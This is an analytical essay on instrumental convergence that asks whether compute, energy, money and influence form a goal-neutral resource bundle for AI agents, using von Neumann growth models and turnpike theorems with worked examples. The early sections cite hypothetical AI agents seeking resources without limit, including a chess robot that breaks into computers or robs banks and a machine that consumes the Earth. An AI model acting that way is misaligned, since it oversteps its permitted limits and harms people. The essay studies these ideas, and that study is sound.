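# Whether a goal-neutral bundle of resources exists for AI agents

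## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions to achieve its goals, such as a person, a firm or an AI system that plans and acts on its own. Writers on AI risk use the claim to predict something about a capable system without knowing what the system is for. The means they mention most are resources such as computing power, energy, money and influence. Economists who study growth have a similar but stronger result. In some of their models, the best mix of resources to build up over a long period depends on the technology of production and hardly at all on the planner's final goal. A goal-neutral bundle is a mix of resources,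 in fixed proportions, that is the best one to build up whatever the final goal. The question is whether compute, energy, money and influence make up such a bundle for AI agents.

Suppose one agent wants to prove theorems and another wants to build telescopes. Each has a bank account and permission to trade, and a stranger sees only their purchases. In the first month, each agent rents servers, signs electricity contracts and hires a lawyer. Years later, one of them orders several tonnes of optical glass, and the stranger can tell which agent wants to build telescopes. Could the stranger have worked this out from the earlier purchases?

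An agent with a modest-sounding goal may still acquire vast resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs. The telescope builder could also use supercomputers, to design mirrors and run factories. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an explainer on a web forum devoted to reasoning and AI, gives the example of a superconducting cable built by aliens. The cable is unsurprising because the aliens would have needed to move energy efficiently whether they were making cars or computers. But a purchase that suits almost any purpose gives the stranger little evidence of a particular one. The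 amounts can be more informative. If the theorem prover buys ten times as much computing as steel and the telescope builder does the reverse, the stranger can tell them apart even if their shopping lists contain the same items.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources, use them efficiently, protect themselves and protect their goals. In his talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy that can still do work) and matter, and said that having more of them helps "for almost all goals".

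Omohundro's favourite example is a robot that cares only about winning at chess. The robot needs computing power, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it acquires the subgoal of getting both. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that nothing in a goal that mentions only chess rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks. He later condensed the idea in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), writing that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. The second condition makes the claim depend on whether resources do help, which has to be checked for each goal and each resource. It also leaves out what the agent gives up to get the resources.

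The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its name and its usual wording. He argued that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed nearly the same resources as Omohundro, including time, space, matter and free energy, and added computation, which a superintelligent system could use to run faster or for longer. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that most people have no urge to fill out a tax return, yet filing one is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else.

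Philosophers, including Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*, dispute how far the claim reaches, but even its defenders claim less than the stranger's problem requires. Bostrom's thesis is about usefulness, not how much of one resource an agent should want for each unit of another. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, illustrates this with four systems: one that maximizes paperclips, one that maximizes diamonds, one that wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible, and one that works for a flourishing civilization. All four would want to transport matter and energy efficiently, but their best overall strategies would differ.

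Omohundro's account of how agents divide their resources counts against a common bundle. Omohundro (2007) wrote in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improving systems will allocate their resources by "a universal principle", and in the 2013 piece he spelled out what he called the resource balance principle. An agent should shift resources among its parts until a little more of them would add equally to its expected utility (its goal, expressed as a number to maximize) wherever it put them. The rule is the same for every agent, but each agent applies it to its own utility, so the resulting mix can differ between agents.

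Suppose each agent has $100 to divide between computing and materials. For the theorem prover, 1% more computing yields 0.9% more output and 1% more materials yields 0.1% more. For the telescope builder, the figures are 0.3% and 0.7%. The theorem prover then balances its budget at $90 of computing and $10 of materials, because at that point one more dollar on either adds about 1% to its output. The telescope builder balances at $30 and $70. Both have followed Omohundro's rule, and both want both resources, as Bostrom would expect, but an observer could tell them apart by their spending.

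The agents in this example spend all their resources directly on their goals. An agent with forty years ahead of it might do better to invest for the first few decades in resources that produce more resources. Its reasons for buying a chip or a generator would then depend less on whether it wants theorems or telescopes and more on how fast its total stock grows. Growth theory covers this case in detail.

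### The turnpike

In American English, a turnpike is a highway. In 1958 the American economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow used the word for a pattern they had found in the most efficient ways for an economy to accumulate capital. A turnpike is fast, but it rarely runs exactly from where we are to where we want to go, according to *Optimal Growth*, a set of notes on the history of economic thought from the HET Website.

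Suppose two towns are 200 miles apart, joined by a direct minor road on which drivers manage 40 miles an hour. Ten miles to one side, a parallel highway carries traffic at 80. The direct trip takes five hours. Taking the highway adds twenty miles but cuts the trip to three hours: a quarter of an hour to reach it, two and a half hours on it, and a quarter of an hour to drive back. The detour saves time only on long trips. If the towns were ten miles apart, a driver could arrive in the time it takes to reach the highway. A driver bound for a different distant town along the highway would join it at the same place and drive at the same speed, but take a different exit.

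In the economic version, the distance is time and the highway is a set of proportions between goods. An economy uses its stocks of many goods to make next year's goods, and some mixes of stocks can grow faster than others. One mix gives the fastest growth possible with every good growing at the same rate. A planner who has long enough does best to move quickly to something near that mix, stay near it for most of the period, and move to the mix actually wanted as the end approaches. Nobody has to want the fast-growing mix for itself, because it is the quickest way to have a great deal of whatever is wanted later. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) states that long, efficient paths of accumulation remain near a Neumann ray most of the time. A Neumann ray is a path of maximal balanced growth, named after John von Neumann, whose growth model the result comes from.

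Applied to AI agents, this would add a claim about proportions to Bostrom's claim about usefulness. The theorem prover and the telescope builder would want the same goods in the same ratios for most of the time they operate, because the technology available to both makes that ratio grow fastest. The stranger would learn nothing about their goals from the amounts they held until one of them left that ratio to pursue its own goal. But anyone who knew the technology could work out the ratio beforehand, so an agent that left it early would reveal something about its goal or about how little time it expected to have.

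The analogy holds only if both drivers can reach their towns from the same highway. If the telescope builder needs something that takes thirty years to develop and can't be obtained from a general stock of machines at the last minute, such as highly refined mirror-grinding skills, it has to leave the highway early or never join it.

### Three questions

A resource could belong in a goal-neutral bundle only if, for every goal, it is useful, agents want it in the same proportion to other resources, and it is worth what they must give up to get it. Writing on this subject often fails to distinguish these three conditions.

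A billion dollars would help almost anyone, including a nurse who wants her children well educated and a man who wants to restore steam engines. Few people try to earn that much, and they are not being foolish. The attempt would take most of a working life and would probably fail, and meanwhile the children would grow up and the engines would rust. The money would be useful for the nurse's goal, but that doesn't make it worth trying to earn. Whether it is worth trying depends, for the same goal, on her situation, her odds and her alternatives.

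Resources can also be useful to nearly everybody without being wanted in the same proportions. Nearly everybody can use spare hours and money, but a person who wants to play the piano well takes a part-time job to get the hours, while a person who wants a racing yacht works weekends to get the money. Conversely, resources can be wanted in a fixed proportion without being useful to nearly everybody. Anyone who wants bicycles, whether for racing or for delivering letters, wants two wheels for each frame, but plenty of people want no bicycles. The two-to-one ratio comes from how bicycles work, and growth theory gives the same sort of reason for its fixed mix.

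No resource is useful for every goal. An agent whose final goal was to own as little as possible, for example, would only want to get rid of any money it had. Bostrom's "wide range" of goals is a more sensible standard, as long as one keeps asking how wide the range is.

Bostrom was more careful than many who cite him about when acquiring resources is worth the effort. He expected a superintelligent system without rivals to gather resources almost without limit. Once such a system can build self-replicating space probes, one successful launch opens up a large part of the universe, so even resources of slight value would repay the effort. In a footnote, he describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, but only as long as doing so sacrifices nothing that matters to it. An agent that lacks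 the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that getting more isn't worth any investment, and a late starter may find that competitors have already taken what there was. On Bostrom's account, then, whether an agent pursues a resource depends on the agent's capabilities and competitors as well as on whether the resource would help. Present-day agents have budgets and competitors, so acquiring resources is harder for them than for a superintelligent system without rivals.

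### General and goal-specific capital

Capital, in the economist's sense, is anything an agent builds up now to produce with later. General capital consists of resources that help produce more of one another and are useful for many goals. For example, power stations supply chip factories with electricity, chips run the design software and control systems of power stations, and both could serve the theorem prover or the telescope builder. Goal-specific capital helps with one goal or a few and loses most of its value when the goal changes. Examples include a finished eight-metre telescope mirror and a large library of lemmas in a narrow branch of number theory, which would help the theorem prover a great deal but have almost no use for the telescope builder.

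The definition of general capital has two parts, and a resource can satisfy one without the other. Gold in a vault converts readily into other things but produces nothing. A machine tool that makes parts for other machine tools is highly productive but may not help an agent whose goal lies outside engineering.

Fungibility is how easily an agent can use a resource for a purpose other than the one it was gained for. Cash is highly fungible, the mirror is barely fungible, and a warehouse falls somewhere between, depending on the town. Fungibility also depends on what the agent knows how to do. Bostrom's claim that time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal carries the condition "with mature technology". A system that could rearrange atoms at will could use a telescope mirror as a few tonnes of matter, but an agent that has to sell the mirror would have perhaps a dozen potential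 buyers in the world. Resources therefore can't be sorted permanently into general and goal-specific, and a list drawn up for a superintelligence may be wrong for an agent that buys through ordinary markets.

### The four candidates

Compute, meaning processing capacity and the chips that supply it, looks all-purpose because an AI agent needs it to think about anything. With more compute, an agent can run faster and in more copies.

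Energy seems all-purpose because every physical process, including computing, uses some. It is the only candidate on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's basic lists.

Money looks all-purpose because people will exchange nearly anything for it, so an agent can put off deciding what it needs. The chess robot's books and tutors were examples of things money could buy.

Influence, meaning the ability to get people and institutions to act as one needs, looks all-purpose because most goals at some point require others to cooperate, or at least not interfere. The case for it is usually made in terms of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who holds that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition". If power just means being able to get what one wants, every agent has a use for it, but that definition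 leaves open whether a seat on a committee, a large following or a friend in the ministry counts as power for a given agent. Tarsney also notes that the concept plays little explicit part in Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's.

Money, too, is absent from Bostrom's basic resources. He mentions wealth and influence when he describes why humans accumulate, then argues that a system with no society around it would also have reason to accumulate, but that it would accumulate physical things. Compute and energy are physical in this sense. An engineer could write down how much electricity and how many machines it takes to make a chip, and how many chips it takes to run a power station. Growth models are built from such quantities and have no obvious place for political connections.

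## The von Neumann growth model, where the target does not change the mix

Circular dependencies like the one between power stations and chip factories make growth hard to plan, because how much of one good to build depends on the others. Von Neumann (1945) found a way to handle all these dependencies at once in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the English translation of work he had presented at a Princeton seminar in 1932.

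Von Neumann's model is a list of production processes, each of which uses up certain amounts of goods at the start of a period and yields certain amounts at the end. The list may include several ways to make the same good, and processes that yield two goods together. A machine that wears out slowly counts as a different good at each age. A job that takes five periods counts as five processes, with half-finished products in between. With these conventions, the list can describe a steelworks or a data centre about equally well.

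The model's assumptions are harder to accept. It assumes that every process works equally well at any scale and that labour and natural resources never run short. Workers consume only the necessities of life, which the model treats as one more input to production, and all other income is reinvested. Von Neumann remarked that most of his idealisations were irrelevant and declined to discuss the matter, but the assumption that all other income is reinvested matters a great deal for agents with goals.

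Von Neumann looked for states in which the whole economy "expands without change of structure", meaning that every process grows by the same factor in every period. He proved that such a state always exists. Its growth factor, the number by which stocks multiply in one period, is the highest that balanced growth can reach. The factor depends only on the list of processes, so people's wants don't affect it, apart from the workers' necessities. The factor is unique, but more than one set of proportions, called a von Neumann ray, may achieve it.

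The model also yields a set of prices, with an interest factor equal to the growth factor. At these prices, no process makes a profit and every process in use breaks even. The prices needn't match those in any real market, and are used here to measure how much growth a plan wastes.

### The planning problem of 1958

Von Neumann's model has no target. Paul Samuelson added one in a 1949 memorandum for RAND, an American research organisation, and Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, date turnpike theory from that memorandum. The public version appeared in the 1958 book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow.

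A planner starts with given stocks of goods and has a fixed number of periods. The planner decides in advance what proportions to end with, say three tractors for every lorry, and tries to finish with as many such sets as possible. Stocks held along the way matter only for what they contribute to the final stocks.

Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow argued that a planner with enough time should take the turnpike "no matter where we start, and where we desire to end up" (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, 2025), rather than hold three tractors for every lorry throughout and let both grow. In a long plan, a small difference in the growth factor compounds until it outweighs the loss from converting to tractors and lorries at the end.

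### Finding the ray for compute and energy

Readers can check the claim by hand in a small economy with invented numbers. It has two goods, compute and energy, and one recipe for each. A recipe is the amount of each good needed now to make one unit of a good in the next period.

| To make, next period | Compute used up now | Energy used up now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of compute | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 unit of energy | 0.4 | 0.1 |

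On the ray, both stocks grow by the same factor, so the stocks needed now are a scaled-down copy of those wanted next period. If next period's stocks are C units of compute and E units of energy, and s is the scale, then producing these stocks takes 0.2C + 0.4E of compute now, which must equal sC, and 0.3C + 0.1E of energy now, which must equal sE.

The first condition gives E/C = (s − 0.2)/0.4, and the second gives E/C = 0.3/(s − 0.1). Setting these equal gives (s − 0.2)(s − 0.1) = 0.12, or s² − 0.3s − 0.1 = 0, so s is either 0.5 or −0.2.

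These numbers are called the eigenvalues of the recipe table. Each has a matching mix, called an eigenvector, that keeps its proportions when the recipes act on it. For s = 0.5, the ratio E/C is 0.3/0.4, so the mix is four units of compute to three of energy, or 57% compute. Current stocks are half of next period's stocks, so the growth factor is 1/0.5 = 2. For example, 40 units of compute and 30 of energy are exactly enough to make 80 of compute and 60 of energy. The compute recipe uses 16 of compute and 24 of energy, and the energy recipe uses 24 of compute and 6 of energy.

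The other solution, −0.2, goes with a mix of one unit of compute to minus one unit of energy. Nobody can own minus one unit of energy, so no economy grows along that mix. But the value −0.2 determines how quickly the planner's target stops mattering.

No plan can beat a factor of two for long, because each recipe uses half a unit of inputs in total for each unit of output, so 100 units of stock, in whatever mix, can make at most 200. But a planner who starts away from the ray and always uses everything eventually cannot continue. Suppose the planner starts with 60 units of compute and 40 of energy, a mix less than three percentage points from the ray. The next stocks are 100 of each, then 300 of compute and 100 of energy, then 100 of compute and 700 of energy. The total doubles each time, but the following step would require producing a negative amount of energy. To keep going, the planner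 has to leave part of the 60 units of compute idle at the beginning.

### Working back from two opposite targets

Suppose one planner wants only compute at the end and another wants only energy. No two targets in this economy are further apart. Each planner can find the right mix for every earlier period by working backward from the end, calculating at each step what the recipes require one period before.

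To end with 100 units of compute and no energy, the planner needs 20 units of compute and 30 of energy one period earlier, so compute makes up 40% of the stock. The period before that, the planner needs 16 of compute and 9 of energy, which is 64% compute. To end with 100 units of energy instead, the planner needs 40 of compute and 10 of energy one period earlier, which is 80% compute. The table continues the calculation.

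| Periods before the end | Compute share, if only compute is wanted | Compute share, if only energy is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| 6 | 57.3% | 56.9% |

Four periods before the end, compute makes up 58% of one planner's stocks and 56% of the other's, even though their targets have nothing in common. Six periods before the end, the shares differ by less than half a percentage point. Ten periods before the end, it would be almost impossible to tell from the stocks which planner was which.

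One period before the end, the planner who wants energy holds twice as large a share of compute as the planner who wants compute, because the energy recipe uses mostly compute and the compute recipe uses mostly energy. An observer who assumed that the planner holding more compute wanted compute would mistake each planner's goal for the other's.

Ignoring the ray greatly reduces the final stock. Suppose the compute planner starts with 40 units of compute and 60 of energy, the perfect mix for the last step, and has ten periods. If the planner keeps that 40% compute mix for nine periods, the stock can grow by only 25% a period because compute runs short. Converting everything to compute in the tenth period then gives about 1,490 units. If the planner instead leaves 30 units of energy idle in the first period and follows the mixes from the backward calculation, the result is about 71,700 units.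 A planner who wants energy and always holds the 80% compute mix does even worse, because energy runs so short that the stock shrinks by 23% each period.

### Why the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.4

The gaps between the table's entries and the ray's 57.1% are multiplied by −0.4 with each step back from the end. For the compute planner, they are about 43 points at the end, then −17, 7, −3 and 1. The multiplier is the ratio of the two eigenvalues, −0.2/0.5.

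To see why, split the target into two parts, one for each eigenvector. A stock of 100 units of compute and no energy is the sum of

- 57.1 of compute and 42.9 of energy, which is exactly the ray's mix, and
- 42.9 of compute and −42.9 of energy, which is the impossible mix.

Going back one period multiplies the first part by 0.5 and the second by −0.2. The first becomes 28.6 of compute and 21.4 of energy, and the second becomes −8.6 and 8.6. They add up to 20 of compute and 30 of energy, the same amounts we calculated directly from the recipes. Each step back makes the second part 0.4 times as large relative to the first (0.2/0.5). The second part also changes sign each time, so the shares alternate between the two sides of the ray.

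The target of pure energy has the same first part, but its second part is −57.1 of compute and 57.1 of energy. The two planners therefore differ only in the part that dies away, and the mix that remains depends only on the recipes. For any target made of these two goods, the first part is a positive amount of the ray's mix, so the calculation always leads back to that mix.

The same arithmetic, run forwards, explains what happened to the planner who used everything. A gap from the ray that shrinks to 0.4 of its size with each step back grows 2.5 times with each step forward, so an error of 3 points becomes about 7, then 18, then 45.

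How quickly the target's effect on the mix fades depends on how much the goods rely on each other. Suppose a unit of compute took 0.45 of compute and 0.05 of energy, and a unit of energy took 0.05 of compute and 0.45 of energy, so that each good was made almost entirely from itself. The growth factor would still be 2, but the eigenvalues would be 0.5 and 0.4, and the gap would shrink by only 20% with each period further back from the end. In the original economy, the target moves the mix by less than one percentage point five or more periods before the end. In this one, that would be true only eighteen or more periods before the end. If a period lasted two years, these distances would be 10 and 36 years.

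Mathematicians have since found the same pattern in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time to minimize a chosen quantity. Trélat and Zuazua survey this work and prove that, for a standard class of such problems, the distance from the turnpike at time t in a plan of length T is at most C(d₀ + d₁)(e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))). Here d₀ and d₁ are the distances of the starting and end points from the turnpike, and neither C nor ν depends on T or on those two points. The first exponential shrinks as the plan moves away from its start, and the second shrinks with distance from its end. In the compute-and-energy economy, the part that shrinks with distance from the end has a ν of about 0.92, because e^(−0.92) is about 0.4.

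Koopmans's *Economic Growth at a Maximal Rate* (1964) also uses a two-good economy and has a section on what he called a catenary property. A catenary is the curve of a chain hanging between two posts. In a long plan, the distance from the ray roughly follows that shape, large at both ends and small in the middle.

### Radner's theorem

A calculation with two recipes doesn't establish much about an economy with thousands. The 1958 argument covered only two sectors and was not quite complete. In *Prices and the Turnpike*, Roy Radner (1961) proved a general version that applies to any number of goods and to economies with infinitely many processes. For any distance from the von Neumann ray, however small, all the best paths stay within that distance except during a limited number of periods, and the limit is the same however long the plan lasts.

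Radner singles out two of the theorem's conditions as the most restrictive in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* (1973 reprint). First, the planner's preference over final stocks must be homogeneous, which means in effect that a planner who gets twice as rich still wants the same proportions. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips does not meet this condition, because nothing beyond the 32nd is worth anything to it. Second, growth along the ray must be the only kind that breaks even at the ray's prices, and every other way to run the economy must make a loss.

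The planner's final preference must also put a positive value on the ray's own bundle, meaning that a planner who ended with only the ray's mix would have something it wanted. This condition is easier to overlook and more important for agents with unusual goals. The compute planner easily meets it, because 57% of the ray is compute. A planner who wanted only telescope mirrors would not meet it in an economy where no recipe on the ray makes a mirror.

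Radner's method of proof, which economists call the value-loss argument, shows where this condition is needed. The planner in the earlier example has 40 units of compute and 60 of energy, and wants compute. In this economy the ray's prices are equal for the two goods, so the value of a stock is its total, here 100. No plan can more than double a stock's value in one period.

For comparison, under a safe plan the planner discards 30 units of energy, which leaves 40 units of compute and 30 of energy, and stays on the ray to the end. After T periods the stock contains 40 × 2^T units of compute, along with some energy that the planner has no use for. The best plan must end with at least that much compute.

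Suppose a rival plan spends some periods so badly out of balance that the stock grows by only 25% instead of doubling. Each such period loses 37.5% of the value the stock could have had, and later periods can't recover the loss because the value can at most double in each. With one bad period, the final value is at most 62.5 × 2^T. With two, it is at most about 39 × 2^T, which is less than the safe plan's 40 × 2^T even if the whole stock is compute. The best plan therefore has at most one such period, regardless of the plan's length, because the factor 2^T cancels.

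Smaller departures cause smaller losses, so the best plan can contain more of them. If each bad period lost only 5%, the best plan could contain up to seventeen such periods. But that limit does not depend on the plan's length, so seventeen periods are a small part of a long enough plan.

The argument fails if the planner puts no value on the ray's bundle. The safe plan then ends with something worth zero to the planner, which any plan can match, so losses can accumulate indefinitely without ruling a plan out. In that case, the theorem implies nothing about what the planner does, including whether it leaves the ray.

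In the small economy, both recipes break even at the ray's prices, so a planner can be far from the ray in a given period and lose nothing, provided that no stock lies idle. Radner's uniqueness condition therefore fails, even though the table shows the paths converging. Lionel McKenzie's *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (1963) extended Radner's result to cases like this. The best paths converge first to a facet, the set of all production plans that break even at the ray's prices, and a second step is needed to show that they approach the ray itself. In the compute-and-energy economy, that step is the forward arithmetic above, which shows that a plan that wastes nothing soon requires negative stocks unless it starts extremely close to the ray. For economies in general, this approach gives a weaker guarantee than Radner's, because it limits the fraction of time that a plan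 spends away from the ray rather than the number of periods.

### What the target still decides

The name "turnpike theorem" now covers several results, which differ in what they let an observer infer. Khan and Piazza describe McKenzie's distinction between early, middle and late turnpikes. In an early turnpike, plans that start from the same stocks but have different targets stay close together at first. In a late turnpike, the stocks of plans with no final date come together in the distant future. Samuelson had in mind the middle turnpike, which concerns plans that may differ at both the start and the end. An observer who watches a theorem prover and a telescope builder with the same opening budget is relying on the early kind.

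The neutral part of a plan is its middle, and a plan needs enough periods to have one. An agent with one period left should hold 40% compute if it wants compute and 80% if it wants energy, which is about as different as mixes get in this economy. With two periods left, it should hold 64% if it wants compute and 48% if it wants energy. In these cases, neither agent would gain from holding the ray's mix. Moving to that mix is worthwhile only if an agent expects to continue for several more periods, which depends more on its circumstances than on what it wants.

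Starting stocks matter too, though they have nothing to do with goals. An agent that begins with 100 units of compute and 30 of energy and another that begins with 40 and 30 do almost equally well on a long plan, because energy limits the first agent and 60 units of its compute sit idle. If the two could trade with outsiders, the first would sell compute and buy energy. An agent that began with too much energy would do the reverse. Someone who saw only these early trades could easily mistake what each agent was short of for its goal. Real economies usually offer several ways to make the same good, so an agent could use some of its surplus instead of leaving it idle, and would take longer to move towards the ray.

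The most demanding assumption is that the 1958 planner gets nothing from the stocks until the last day. An agent that wants theorems would presumably want some before then, and proving them uses computing time that could have gone into growth.

Suppose two agents each spend a quarter of their stock on their goal in every period and reinvest the rest. One spends it all as compute and the other all as energy. Their stocks then grow by 50% a period instead of doubling. The mix that sustains this growth is 65% compute for the first agent and 46% for the second, so the stranger can tell them apart even in the middle of a very long plan. The difference shrinks if they spend less. If each agent spent only 1% of its stock per period, the figures would be 57.4% and 56.7%. The ray is therefore a good guide to agents that save nearly everything, but not to agents that spend much of their stock on their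 goals as they go.

The modern theory has the same limitation. In the problems that Trélat and Zuazua analyse, the system incurs a penalty at each moment for being away from a desired state, and the turnpike is the steady state with the lowest penalty. That steady state depends on the desired state but not on the starting point or the end point. An agent's goal can therefore enter a turnpike model either as the stocks wanted at the end or as a benefit collected along the way, and the mix in the middle stays the same for every goal only in the first case.

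Two agents can hold different mixes because of their forecasts as well as their goals, since recipes change. Suppose a new chip design cut the energy needed for a unit of compute from 0.3 to 0.1. The growth factor would rise from 2 to about 2.8, and the ray would move from 57% compute to 72%. Given enough time, even agents with opposite targets would move to the new ray together. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie 1976) derives turnpike theorems for a growth model that changes over time, without needing a path of balanced growth to exist. But two agents that want exactly the same thing and disagree about when the new chip will arrive would hold different stocks in the meantime, and the difference would reflect their forecasts rather than their goals.

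## The same model with capital that serves only one goal

Both planners in the compute-and-energy economy wanted a good that the economy also needed for growth. Suppose instead that the telescope builder wants only mirrors, which are useless for making compute or energy and of no use to the theorem prover. The compute and energy recipes stay as they were, and a third recipe makes one mirror from 0.1 units of compute, 0.6 units of energy and s mirrors from the period before. A workshop might need old mirrors because it grinds each new one against them and wears some of them out. If s is 0.8, making ten new mirrors uses up eight old ones, and if s is 0 it uses none.

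As before, we start from the target of 100 mirrors and nothing else, and work out what the builder must own in each earlier period.

| Periods before the end | s = 0: compute's share of the stock | s = 0.2: mirrors' share | s = 0.8: mirrors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 22% | 53% |
| 2 | 74% | 7.5% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.8% | 36% |
| 4 | 60% | 1.1% | 34% |
| 5 | 56% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 10 | 57% | 0.005% | 30% |

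When s is 0, the builder owns no mirrors until the last day. One period before the end, it needs 10 units of compute and 60 of energy. Going back from there, the share of compute swings around the ray's 57% and converges to it, as it did for the earlier planners. The gaps are the same size as those of the planner who wanted compute, but each occurs one period further from the end. Because this agent wants something outside the growth process, it spends one extra period off the turnpike.

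When s is 0.2, the builder needs 20 mirrors one period before the end, 4 two periods before, and 0.8 three periods before. Its need for compute and energy also shrinks going back, but only by about half each period, so mirrors soon become a negligible part of the stock. Five periods before the end, the builder has one mirror for every 225 units of other goods.

When s is 0.8, the builder needs 80 mirrors one period before the end, 64 two periods before and 51 three periods before, and it needs compute and energy to make each batch. As the plan gets longer, the mix settles at 31% compute, 39% energy and 30% mirrors. Even a stranger who overlooked the mirrors could identify the builder, because compute makes up 44% of its other goods instead of 57%.

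Extra wealth would not help the builder much in this case. The number of mirrors can grow by a factor of at most 1.25 (1/0.8) each period, so a builder that starts with 10 mirrors can have no more than 93 after ten periods, however many power stations it owns. If it starts with none, it will never have any.

### The condition

Each final mirror requires s^k mirrors k periods before the end. Let T_k be the total compute and energy it requires at that time. Going back one period halves the total needed for compute and energy, as in the two-good economy. It also adds 0.7 units for each mirror the builder must have made by then. So

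T_k = 0.5 T_(k−1) + 0.7 s^(k−1), which gives T_k = 0.7 (s^k − 0.5^k)/(s − 0.5).

The number of mirrors per unit of general goods is s^k divided by T_k. If s is below 0.5, then 0.5^k is much larger than s^k when k is large, and each further period back multiplies the ratio by about 2s, which is 0.4 when s is 0.2. If s is above 0.5, the ratio approaches (s − 0.5)/0.7. For s = 0.8 this is three mirrors to seven units of general goods, so mirrors make up 30% of the stock, as in the table. If s is exactly 0.5, mirrors fade slowly and still make up about 7% of the stock ten periods back.

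General goods double each period and mirrors multiply by 1/s, so the dividing line is s = 0.5. The builder's and theorem prover's mixes stay different, however long the plan, if mirrors multiply more slowly than general goods and making a mirror requires other mirrors. If either condition is false, the mixes converge.

### Basic goods, and economies that come apart

The Italian economist Piero Sraffa made a similar distinction in his 1960 book *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities*. Roncaglia (2009), in *Basic and Non-Basic Products*, describes Sraffa's basic products as those used, directly or indirectly, to produce every commodity. In the mirror economy, compute and energy are basic, and mirrors are non-basic because an economy without them could keep making compute and energy forever.

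Basic goods are therefore useful for any goal that requires making something, though not always in the same proportions, as the builder with s = 0.8 shows.

An appendix to Sraffa's book discusses a non-basic good, which he called beans, that uses a very large proportion of itself in its own production. *Listen to Sraffa's silences* (Sinha, 2024) explains that the profit rate on beans cannot exceed the ratio of their net output to their input. Mirrors with s = 0.8 have the same problem. Eight mirrors become ten, so the profit rate can't exceed 25% even if compute and energy are free, while the basic industries earn 100% a period. For mirrors to earn 100% too, a mirror's price must be twice the cost of its inputs. With compute and energy each priced at 1, that means p = 2(0.7 + 0.8p), so p is about −2.3. No positive price therefore gives mirror producers the same profit rate as builders of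 power stations.

Growth theorists have a test for economies that can split this way. The mathematician David Gale called a set of goods independent if an economy can make everything in the set without using anything outside it, and an economy irreducible if no smaller set of its goods is independent. Compute and energy form an independent set, so the mirror economy is reducible. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* reproduces a reducible example of Gale's with six goods and two growth factors, 1.26 and 1.0. It also cites a result by Kemeny, Morgenstern and Thompson that a reducible economy has finitely many such factors, and that each belongs to a self-contained part of the economy that can expand at that rate by itself.

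With s = 0.8, the growth factors in the mirror economy are 2 and 1.25. At 1.25, the prices that satisfy von Neumann's conditions are zero for compute and energy and positive for mirrors. Compute and energy can grow faster than mirror-making requires, so an agent on that path has no use for an extra unit of either.

Gale's condition is sufficient but not necessary for an economy to have a single growth factor. For example, when s is 0.2, the mirror economy is still reducible, but its only growth factor is 2. Reducibility makes it possible for a goal-specific good to keep its owner away from the common mix, but whether this happens depends on the good's own growth rate.

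Von Neumann avoided the problem by assuming that every process uses or makes at least some of every good, because otherwise the economy "might break up into disconnected parts". He thought the restriction mild, since the amounts could be as small as one liked, but its effect on our agents is drastic. Suppose that making a unit of compute required one ten-thousandth of a mirror, with s at 0.8. Compute and energy could then no longer outgrow mirrors indefinitely, and the economy's growth factor would fall from 2 to just under 1.25. A planner that wanted only compute would have to stock mirrors too. Sixteen periods before the end, mirrors would make up more than a sixth of its stock, and in a longer plan the stock would approach the telescope builder's mix of 31%, 39% and 30%. The two agents would again share a mix, but it would include mirrors and grow much more slowly.

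Recent work still makes assumptions of this kind. In *Where do Competitive Prices Go?*, Yoshihara and Veneziani (2026) prove that competitive prices in their model converge to a set of prices that support the turnpike path. They assume that producing any output requires some of every produced input. This rules out a good like the mirror, which is used only to make more mirrors and to satisfy one agent's wishes.

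### An expensive way to make a mirror

Now suppose an engineer finds a way to make a mirror without using old mirrors. The new recipe takes 5 units of compute and 5 of energy, about fourteen times as much of these goods as the old recipe with s = 0.8. A workshop that already had plenty of mirrors would have no reason to use it.

But a mirror made this way on the last day needs only about 0.02 units of general goods ten periods earlier, because those goods double nine times before the workshop uses them. The old route needs 0.11 mirrors and 0.25 units of general goods at that date. An agent with just enough of everything for the old route would finish with nearly ten times as many mirrors if it neglected its existing mirrors, invested all its compute and energy in growth, and made mirrors the new way at the end.

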